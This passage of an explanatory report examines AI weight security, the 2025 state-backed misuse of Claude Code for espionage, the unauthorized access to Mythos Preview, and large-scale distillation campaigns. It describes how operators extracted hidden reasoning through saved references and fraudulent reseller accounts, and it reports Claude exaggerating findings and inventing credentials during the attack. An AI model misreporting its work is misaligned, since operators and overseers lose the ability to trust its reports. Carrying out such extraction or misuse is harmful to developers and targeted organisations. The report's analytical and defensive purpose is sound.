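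The company also has options between building the model as usual and not building it. RAND's SL5 keeps weights on an isolated network except when the model is serving customers, and much of the unsolved engineering concerns serving customers. A developer could train a powerful model and use it only inside a closed facility until better protection existed. It would give up a great deal of revenue, and the facility still wouldn't keep out every state. But when a company says it can't defend a model against a state, it may partly mean that it can't do so while selling access to millions of people. Selling that access is a commercial decision, and the company bears some responsibility for it.

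How much a company should give up depends on the model. A thief gains little by stealing a model no better than the open-weight models anyone can download, so SL2 or SL3 may be enough. The case for holding back is strong when a model is well ahead of anything the thief has and could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. RAND does not say which models need which level, so companies can agree with its whole analysis and still disagree about whether their next model is safe to build.

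### What governments and auditors could add

Governments can give companies some things they can't buy, such as intelligence about who is planning an attack and how. The Next Web reported that the White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in response to Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Warnings about intruders would be just as useful for protecting weights.

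Companies also need government help to vet staff. A company can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but only a government can check the name against its intelligence files. Officials who have run state hacking operations could also test a company's defences far more realistically than most private testers can. For SL4, RAND already asks for testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and for SL5 it asks for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence.

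In return, a government could reasonably demand that companies meet a standard. RAND studied how the United States enforces security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concluded that a working regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. A company can set requirements in a voluntary policy, but it is poorly placed to enforce them against itself. Anthropic (2026) accepted part of this in its proposals for legislation, which list the theft of weights among the "critical safety incidents" that a law should cover.

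Government help carries a risk because it brings officials closer to the weights they are guarding. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services are willing to act against companies there.

Independent auditors could do some of the checking. Companies have a fair reason not to publish details of their security, since attackers would read them, and Anthropic removes some from the public version of its roadmap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside experts confidential access to test a company's claims and publish their conclusions. An auditor could count the people with access to the weights, look for stray copies, and check that the rule requiring two people's approval has no exceptions made for convenience.

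Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second gives the auditor deeper access and relies less on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Some of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but they are open about these limits. They also warn that findings can go out of date within days or weeks. Even a perfect audit would show only that the company had the defences it described. A state might already have got past those defences using a method unknown to the auditors.

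## State hackers using a hosted model: the 2025 Claude Code campaign

Protecting a model's weights does not stop people from misusing the model through ordinary accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on companies and governments. They did this without stealing the model or breaking into Anthropic's systems.

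### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers had Claude do much of the work of breaking into organisations' networks and finding valuable data there. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some press accounts overstated the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying at least 30 organisations were breached, but that was the number targeted.

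Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed and number of requests, and on the pattern of activity. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

The estimate leaves out some of the most demanding work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had done. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Klein thought that without Claude, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. The AI seems to have let a few skilled people do much more, but it did not let amateurs carry out this kind of espionage.

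Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, later told Congress that an automated monitoring system had flagged suspicious activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Staff then investigated, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The hackers may therefore have kept some of their access for more than three weeks. Anthropic also improved its monitoring and shared technical details with partners, including other AI labs.

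### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had published too little. Its report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "there's nothing in the report" in terms of actionable intelligence. Toby Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), pointed out that without them defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. By contrast, US and allied agencies had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese espionage.

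Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That answer is reasonable for those organisations, but it does little for a small company outside the group. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. She also wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to step in, because defenders could learn from those details.

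Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack reported mounting criticism, including a charge by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that Anthropic's report would help regulate open models out of existence. Meta published such models, so both sides had a commercial interest. The campaign is poor evidence for restricting open models in particular, because the hackers used a closed one.

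China's involvement in the campaign is harder to assess than the misuse of Claude, which Anthropic is well placed to know about because it has records of what its model did. Klein and Graham linked the campaign to China by citing similarities to the infrastructure and behaviour of known state-backed groups, and a list of targets that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. They also said the hackers kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Office hours fit a government employee better than a typical criminal, but they would also fit a private contractor, and a careful impostor could imitate them. The similarities in infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish them, and Klein said he could not reveal everything.

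Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be noticed, instead of a private one. She suggested they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work, as Graham thought likely and Semafor also suggested.

China's government rejected the accusation. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). China routinely denies such accusations, so the denial is weak evidence either way. Still, Lin had a point about the public evidence, because the attribution is Anthropic's judgement, based on material outsiders cannot check.

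### What Congress asked

On November 26 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its leaders acknowledged Anthropic's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the campaign, and wrote that state hackers could misuse American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". A week later Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) asked the National Cyber Director when Anthropic had notified the government, which agencies were helping, and whether the hackers had targeted any American agencies or contractors.

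Graham testified for Anthropic at the December 17 hearing, which the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) records in full. In his written testimony, he described the targets as systems belonging to foreign governments and global companies, although some members spoke of an attack on the United States. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, thanked Anthropic for its report.

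Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, was grateful for the disclosure but asked why detection had taken about two weeks. He thought a request to find weaknesses in a computer system should be flagged immediately, and he asked whether the country needed baseline standards for AI products. Graham answered that the hackers had invested heavily in hiding their activity. Royal Hansen, a Google executive, answered the question about standards by describing a voluntary framework that Google had released, but he did not say whether companies should have to follow one.

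Graham asked Congress for more government testing of models, better ways to share information about threats, and support for defenders. He also argued for keeping advanced chips from China. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, made a similar case from outside the company. He said American developers can add safeguards to their own models but would lose that control once China had equally capable models.

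### How much blame Anthropic deserves

The hackers chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so they deserve most of the blame. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the Chinese government shares it. But Anthropic had sold the tool, and its safeguards had failed to stop the campaign at the start. It could have foreseen the misuse, because in August 2025, a month before it detected the campaign, it had reported that Chinese hackers were using its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam.

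The remaining question is whether Anthropic took reasonable care. Magaziner's instant flag would be difficult to use, because security professionals ask models to look for weaknesses all the time. Suppose one in 10,000 such requests comes from an attacker, and a detector catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 from attackers and 9,999 from innocent users. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, and blocking every flagged user would mostly hurt defenders. A company can do better by watching for suspicious behaviour that continues over time, which is how Anthropic says it eventually caught this group, but attackers can do damage while the evidence builds up.

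Two weeks might therefore be a respectable result, or it might be a poor one, since Anthropic improved its detection afterwards and could perhaps have done so earlier. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing how many accounts were involved, how soon the first warning signs appeared, and how quickly the company usually catches such groups. Stricter identity checks before allowing heavy use for security work might also have helped, although a state can supply convincing false identities.

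In its report, Anthropic also justifies releasing a model that people can misuse this way by arguing that the same abilities are crucial for defence. It says its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this campaign. This is a good reason to give such a model to defenders, but a less convincing reason to sell it to everyone, because the organisations that suffer the break-ins may not be the ones that benefit.

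Anthropic's defenders put more weight on the fact that it detected the campaign, stopped it and told the public. They argue that it might not do so again if disclosure led to punishment. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* similarly argues that only the companies that run the models can see this kind of misuse, so outsiders depend on them to report it, and security teams that dismiss the reports as hype may miss useful warnings. A 2015 law follows similar reasoning by protecting companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats. At the time of the hearing, it was due to expire within weeks.

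The argument is sound but limited. If regulators penalised only the misuse that companies chose to reveal, a careful company with good monitoring could look worse than a careless one that never checked. But disclosure can count in a company's favour only for what it did after discovering the problem. If Anthropic had ignored obvious warnings for months, an honest report afterwards would not have excused it. A government can also reduce the temptation to stay silent by requiring every developer to report serious misuse and punishing those that hide it.

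Companies also gain from disclosure. Forrester calls such reports marketing, designed to show customers that the company caught and fixed the problem, and Semafor described Anthropic as boasting. Congress mostly praised the company, and much of the criticism from researchers was that it had disclosed too little. That criticism does not seem to have deterred Anthropic, which published another misuse report in September 2026. Under that report, Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and hacking groups, lists 37 labels like the one Anthropic gave the group behind the 2025 campaign.

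### What the company could do because it hosted the model

Anthropic's response depended on Claude running on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The hackers would have been much harder to deal with if they had run their own copy of the model.

| Task | What Anthropic did in 2025 | If the hackers had run their own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the misuse | Its monitoring flagged the activity within two weeks | It would have to hear from victims or investigators |
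| Stop it | It banned accounts over ten days | It would have no accounts to ban |
| Warn the victims | It notified affected organisations | It would have no record of whom the hackers had attacked |
| Prevent a repeat | It improved monitoring for all users | It could change later models, but not the copy |

A company with these powers has a duty to use them. It is fair to expect a developer to monitor its own service, though not a stolen copy of its model. But a ban closes an account without catching the person behind it, who can open another or switch to a different company's model. Anthropic said it could see only what happened on Claude. Sharing indicators with other labs helps, but it is the job of governments to identify hackers abroad, prosecute them and put pressure on the state behind them.

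At the hearing, a congressman asked Graham how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of incidents like this one. Graham said he was not familiar with the details. If the company's representative did not know, the arrangements for passing on warnings probably needed work.

### Mythos Preview and the contractor

A developer can also limit who gets the model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. Because of the risk of misuse, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, including major technology vendors, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, the programme was meant to help organisations detect and respond to attacks.

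Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos the same day, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026). They belonged to a private online group that collected information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web recounts that Bloomberg revealed the access on April 21, after the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group combined that person's access with details other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up, and guessed where to find the model.

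The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. The live demonstration makes the group's access credible, but it is harder for outsiders to verify that the group did not use Mythos for attacks. Anthropic could check this in its own records.

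The person who shared the access is to blame for that, and the contractor is responsible for supervising its staff. But Anthropic shares the responsibility, because it chose the contractor, decided what the contractor could reach, and had judged the model too risky for general release. If someone with a contractor's login could find Mythos by guessing, Anthropic or the contractor had set up the access badly. Either could have limited each login to the models its user needed. Anthropic had particular reason to watch closely in the first days of a restricted release, yet the group kept its access for two weeks. The company's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests it may have learned of the problem from journalists.

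Meta's release of LLaMA had already shown that one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to defeat a restricted release. Anthropic, however, had given its partners only access to the model, which it could withdraw, whereas Meta could not take back the weights it had handed over. Restricting access to a hosted model is therefore a much better safeguard than approving people to download the weights, provided that the developer treats its partners' security as part of its own.

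Restrictions also have drawbacks, and governments impose them as well as companies. In August 2026 a group of senators criticised the US administration for limiting access to models through decisions that could be "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", CyberScoop reported. Anthropic had been under export controls for a time. The senators noted that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had to rely on a Chinese open-weight model when it was breached. A rule meant to keep a powerful model from attackers can leave defenders with a worse one, so whoever sets the rule should be able to explain who gets access and why.

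### Attackers with other options

Attackers who cannot use Claude can turn to other models. Graham warned in written testimony that many models available in 2025 could soon be able to carry out a similar campaign. The hacker behind several of the South Korean breaches in autumn 2026 relied mainly on a model from DeepSeek.

An attacker can also buy access to an American model through a reseller, in which case a ban may affect only the reseller's account. Josh Brecheen, a Republican who co-led the December hearing, had predicted that attackers would find other routes even if American companies improved their safeguards. Safeguards can still keep attackers away from the most capable models. This matters more when those models are further ahead of open ones.

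Graham wrote in his testimony that the 2025 campaign used no fundamentally new techniques, and Beaumont wrote that defenders already had ways to detect the ones it used. This puts much of the responsibility for prevention on the organisations that attackers target, but many have been slow to act. Coates told Congress, citing a 2025 Verizon report, that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and typically took 32 days to do so. Attackers could begin exploiting the most serious known flaws on a large scale in about five days. AI developers cannot install the fixes for these organisations, but governments can require banks, hospitals and other critical services to install them.

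## The distillation campaigns against American models, 2024 to 2026

A developer that hosts its own model can ban hackers, but it also sells the model's answers to anyone with an account, and a competitor can use those answers to train its own model. From January 2025, American companies and later the US government accused a growing number of Chinese developers of collecting answers for this purpose on a large scale, often through fraudulent accounts. There is fairly strong evidence that large campaigns took place, but much weaker evidence that they explain the quality of Chinese models.

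### From suspicion to accusation

The dispute began with R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and anyone could download it. Within days, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details. OpenAI did not show customers o1's full reasoning traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of manipulating the interface to reveal them.

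*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and the model's reply. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, was responsible for only about 150,000, or 1% of the total.

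In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic said the campaign ran from April 22 to June 5.

The US government made its own accusation on September 8, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "core" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

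Anthropic's own report that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered seven companies. It left out StepFun and added Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Secretly used Claude to answer customers of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges |
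| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same to some of its own customers who were using coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted reasoning traces and used Claude to clean them up |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No count | Not given | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges |
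| MiniMax | No count | Not given | Set up a reseller through a shell company to collect exchanges |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months. The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June accusation, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

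On September 30, OpenAI reported another campaign, which had started by early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

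### Resellers and their logs

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users generally go through resellers. A customer sends a prompt to the reseller's server, often called a transfer station. The server forwards the prompt to Claude through one of many accounts registered outside China, then returns the answer. Anthropic can see the account but not the customer using it.

A chain of suppliers sets up the accounts. Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, describes businesses that register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and accept Chinese payment methods. Some forge identity documents. If forgery fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the identity checks in person. Anthropic adds that resellers use stolen credit cards and API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account.

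Most of the resellers' customers have nothing to do with distillation. They include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70–90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several people. Some resellers cheat their customers by using a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

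*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes how resellers also record their customers' exchanges and sell them as training data. A student who buys cheap access to Claude may unknowingly be helping to train a Chinese model. The company that buys the records does not need a Claude account, so Anthropic cannot stop it by banning accounts. Anthropic says SenseTime obtained some of its data this way.

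These networks are hard to shut down. In February Anthropic described one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. When Anthropic later banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying the reseller is not enough to identify the company doing the distilling.

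### How the labs recognised the traffic

A single prompt used to collect training data can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, and many customers might write something similar. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

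Some campaigns sent a lot of traffic through each account. Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Alibaba also added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags, which should have made the requests easy to group.

Moonshot's traffic would have been much harder to spot by volume. Over ten days, the company relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. The requests also came from real users, so they would have varied as much as normal traffic does.

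Claude's interface withheld the model's full reasoning and returned a coded reference to it, which a customer's software could send back to let the model continue where it had stopped. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. DeepSeek allegedly used the same method.

If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek also wronged their own customers by sending their data to an American company when they thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. One user, probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on a person in Chengdu. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic bears little blame for receiving data it had not asked for, but these examples show how much a model's host can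 see.

### How strong the attribution is

Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, which in February it based on IP addresses, technical data attached to requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

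Details like these are more convincing than an internet address, which anyone can disguise. To frame Moonshot, an impostor would have had to imitate its senior staff over millions of requests, which seems unlikely. A more plausible alternative to distillation is that some of the traffic came from employees using Claude for everyday work. The US agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code to develop its own software, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems. Such use would still break Anthropic's ban on use in China, but it would mean that not all of the traffic was distillation.

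Anthropic can count a company's requests more reliably than it can tell what the company did with the answers. It sometimes had evidence of how they were used. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. The evidence against MiniMax's reseller is weaker. Anthropic inferred that the service existed to collect training data because it offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, but the service could have been run just to make money.

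Outsiders can check very little of this. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank that wants stronger protection for US models, warns that the counts come from the provider and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and in February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. Support from three government agencies makes the claims more credible only to the extent that the agencies relied on their own intelligence rather than on the labs.

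Some evidence is public. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from o1 into 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers confirm that Chinese developers trained on American outputs, but not that they used fake accounts or did so in enormous volumes.

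Users have also noticed Chinese models calling themselves Claude. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that a model trained to predict another model's text picks up the other model's common phrases. But the web is now full of AI-written text, so a model could pick up such phrases even if its developer never queried Claude.

### The dates in the government's advisory

The agencies made at least one claim that cannot be right as written. They said DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models, which they listed, "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out later. For example, Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

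The agencies most likely meant R1 and V3 as families of models. DeepSeek kept both names for later versions. It updated R1 in May 2025, by which time Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews were available, and released V3.2 in December 2025, after every model on the list. Even so, the agencies dated the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released. Either the campaign went on for longer than the agencies wrote, or they put some models on the wrong list.

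The mistake matters for the original dispute, but it doesn't undermine the whole advisory. Most of the listed models can't have contributed to the version of R1 that caused alarm in January 2025, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying o1's reasoning, but o1 is not on DeepSeek's list.

### The replies

DeepSeek has denied the accusation about R1. Its researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3, the model R1 was built on, had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. The denial does not cover the campaigns that Anthropic says it detected in 2026.

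The companies said less about the later accusations. None of the six named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In June, Alibaba had not replied even to the state-run Global Times, which instead quoted Tian Feng calling Anthropic's claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

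Chinese officials have been more forthcoming. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers around the world, including American ones, use. It had responded similarly to a July accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

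The ministry is right that American companies also distil rivals' models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk said AI companies generally distil one another, and then answered "Partly", according to Interconnects. But this does not address the charges about false identities, stolen payment details and tricks for extracting hidden reasoning. In private, Chinese officials seem to have accepted that distillation should have some limits. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended the practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

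### How much the copying contributed

The importance of the exchange counts depends on which stage of training they are compared with. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good examples and improve it further with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's technical papers give 14.8 trillion tokens for V3's pretraining and about 800,000 examples for the main fine-tuning of R1. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The low end seems reasonable for reasoning traces because OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples, has roughly 8,300 tokens per prompt, based on about 10 billion tokens for 1.2 million prompts (RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*). The table below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange and compares all the companies against DeepSeek's figures.

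| Exchanges with Claude | Tokens | Compared with V3's pretraining data | Compared with R1's fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report: 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.01% | About a fifth as many |
| DeepSeek, two weeks in July 2026: 12.1 million | 121 billion | 0.8% | 15 times as many |
| MiniMax, February report: 13 million | 130 billion | 0.9% | 16 times as many |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026: 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 10% | 189 times as many |

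The harvested text would make up a tiny part of a model's pretraining data, except perhaps at Alibaba, but it could easily fill a whole fine-tuning set. These estimates are on the high side. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, every token figure would be a tenth as large. Many exchanges also produced no new examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Moonshot may not have saved every customer exchange it relayed.

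Nathan Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. His judgment was sensible at the time, but Anthropic later counted 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks. He took MiniMax's and Moonshot's use more seriously because together they might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a model he worked on. Even so, he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in these companies' capabilities.

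Lambert's main reason is reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of a model's performance. The model has to attempt problems itself and learn from its own successes, and another model's answers cannot replace this. He adds that the strongest teacher is often not the best one, and that researchers have seen a teacher's answers make a student worse. He thinks distillation helps most when a company moves into a field where its model is still weak, such as advanced physics.

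DeepSeek's experiments support this. It trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, compared with 79.8% for the finished R1. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, cites R1-Zero as proof that a developer can produce reasoning without copying it. The proof is not quite conclusive, because V3, the model R1-Zero was built on, had already been trained on some AI-written text from the web.

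A small amount of copied data could still matter more than its size suggests. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a certain kind of problem and makes 64 attempts, it has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, and without a success it has nothing to learn from. If examples copied from another model raise its chance per attempt to 5%, its chance of at least one success rises to 96%, and reinforcement learning can improve it from there. Beren accepts that examples help in this way, but says that getting started is rarely the hard part. He thinks it is much harder to build varied tasks that a model can't cheat on.

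Beren also thinks Chinese companies could manage without American models. American labs pay experts to write out solutions. Chinese labs could do the same with Chinese experts, and they distil mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing access would temporarily set back some labs, and hurt independent ones more than large technology companies. Lambert and Beren both work for organisations that use distillation, so they have a reason to defend it, but they also know from experience what it can do.

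A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it did not quantify the gains.

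The timing does not fit the official's explanation well. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, according to SCSP. The agencies date the earliest campaigns to late 2024, when most of that narrowing had already happened. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, while several of the alleged campaigns were under way. Chinese developers may have been copying earlier without anyone noticing, and a single release can shift the gap substantially. But the figures provide little evidence that distillation caused most of the narrowing.

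The agencies based their claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That shows the companies badly wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Measuring the improvement properly would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies can do for their own models. Without such a test, the best guess is that distillation made fine-tuning faster and cheaper, especially for coding and tool use, and that the companies did most of the remaining work themselves.

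The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, since DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. But the distilled data may have been cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the list price for the output of Anthropic's mid-range models in 2025, 1.5 billion tokens would have cost about $22,500. Distillation may have saved DeepSeek the much larger expense of developing the same abilities without a teacher model.

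### Whether safeguards survive

In February Anthropic wrote that illicit copies were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. By September it said that the safeguards "do not transfer". This is true of account bans and monitoring. It is less certain for refusals, because a student model can learn to refuse if its training examples include refusals. But a company that wants useful answers will probably discard those examples, and the copy would then have no refusals to learn from. Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on refusals.

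Anthropic also claimed that a model distilled from a leading one can become more useful for biological or cyber attacks even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the experiments in enough detail for others to check. If the claim is right, a developer cannot prevent the problem just by training its model to refuse dangerous questions.

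Direct attempts to copy dangerous skills are easier to block. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil the cyber abilities of Fable, its most capable widely available model, and gave up because the safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A careful lab can therefore protect its own model and still not stop the skill from being copied from others.

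Testing the Chinese models would not settle whether distillation removes safeguards. If a copy answers a dangerous question, the safeguards may have been lost in copying, or its developer may never have tried to add any. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A company that can train its models to avoid political subjects can also train them to refuse to help with a cyberattack, so it can't blame a missing safeguard entirely on distillation.

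## What the labs did to protect their outputs, and what more could be asked

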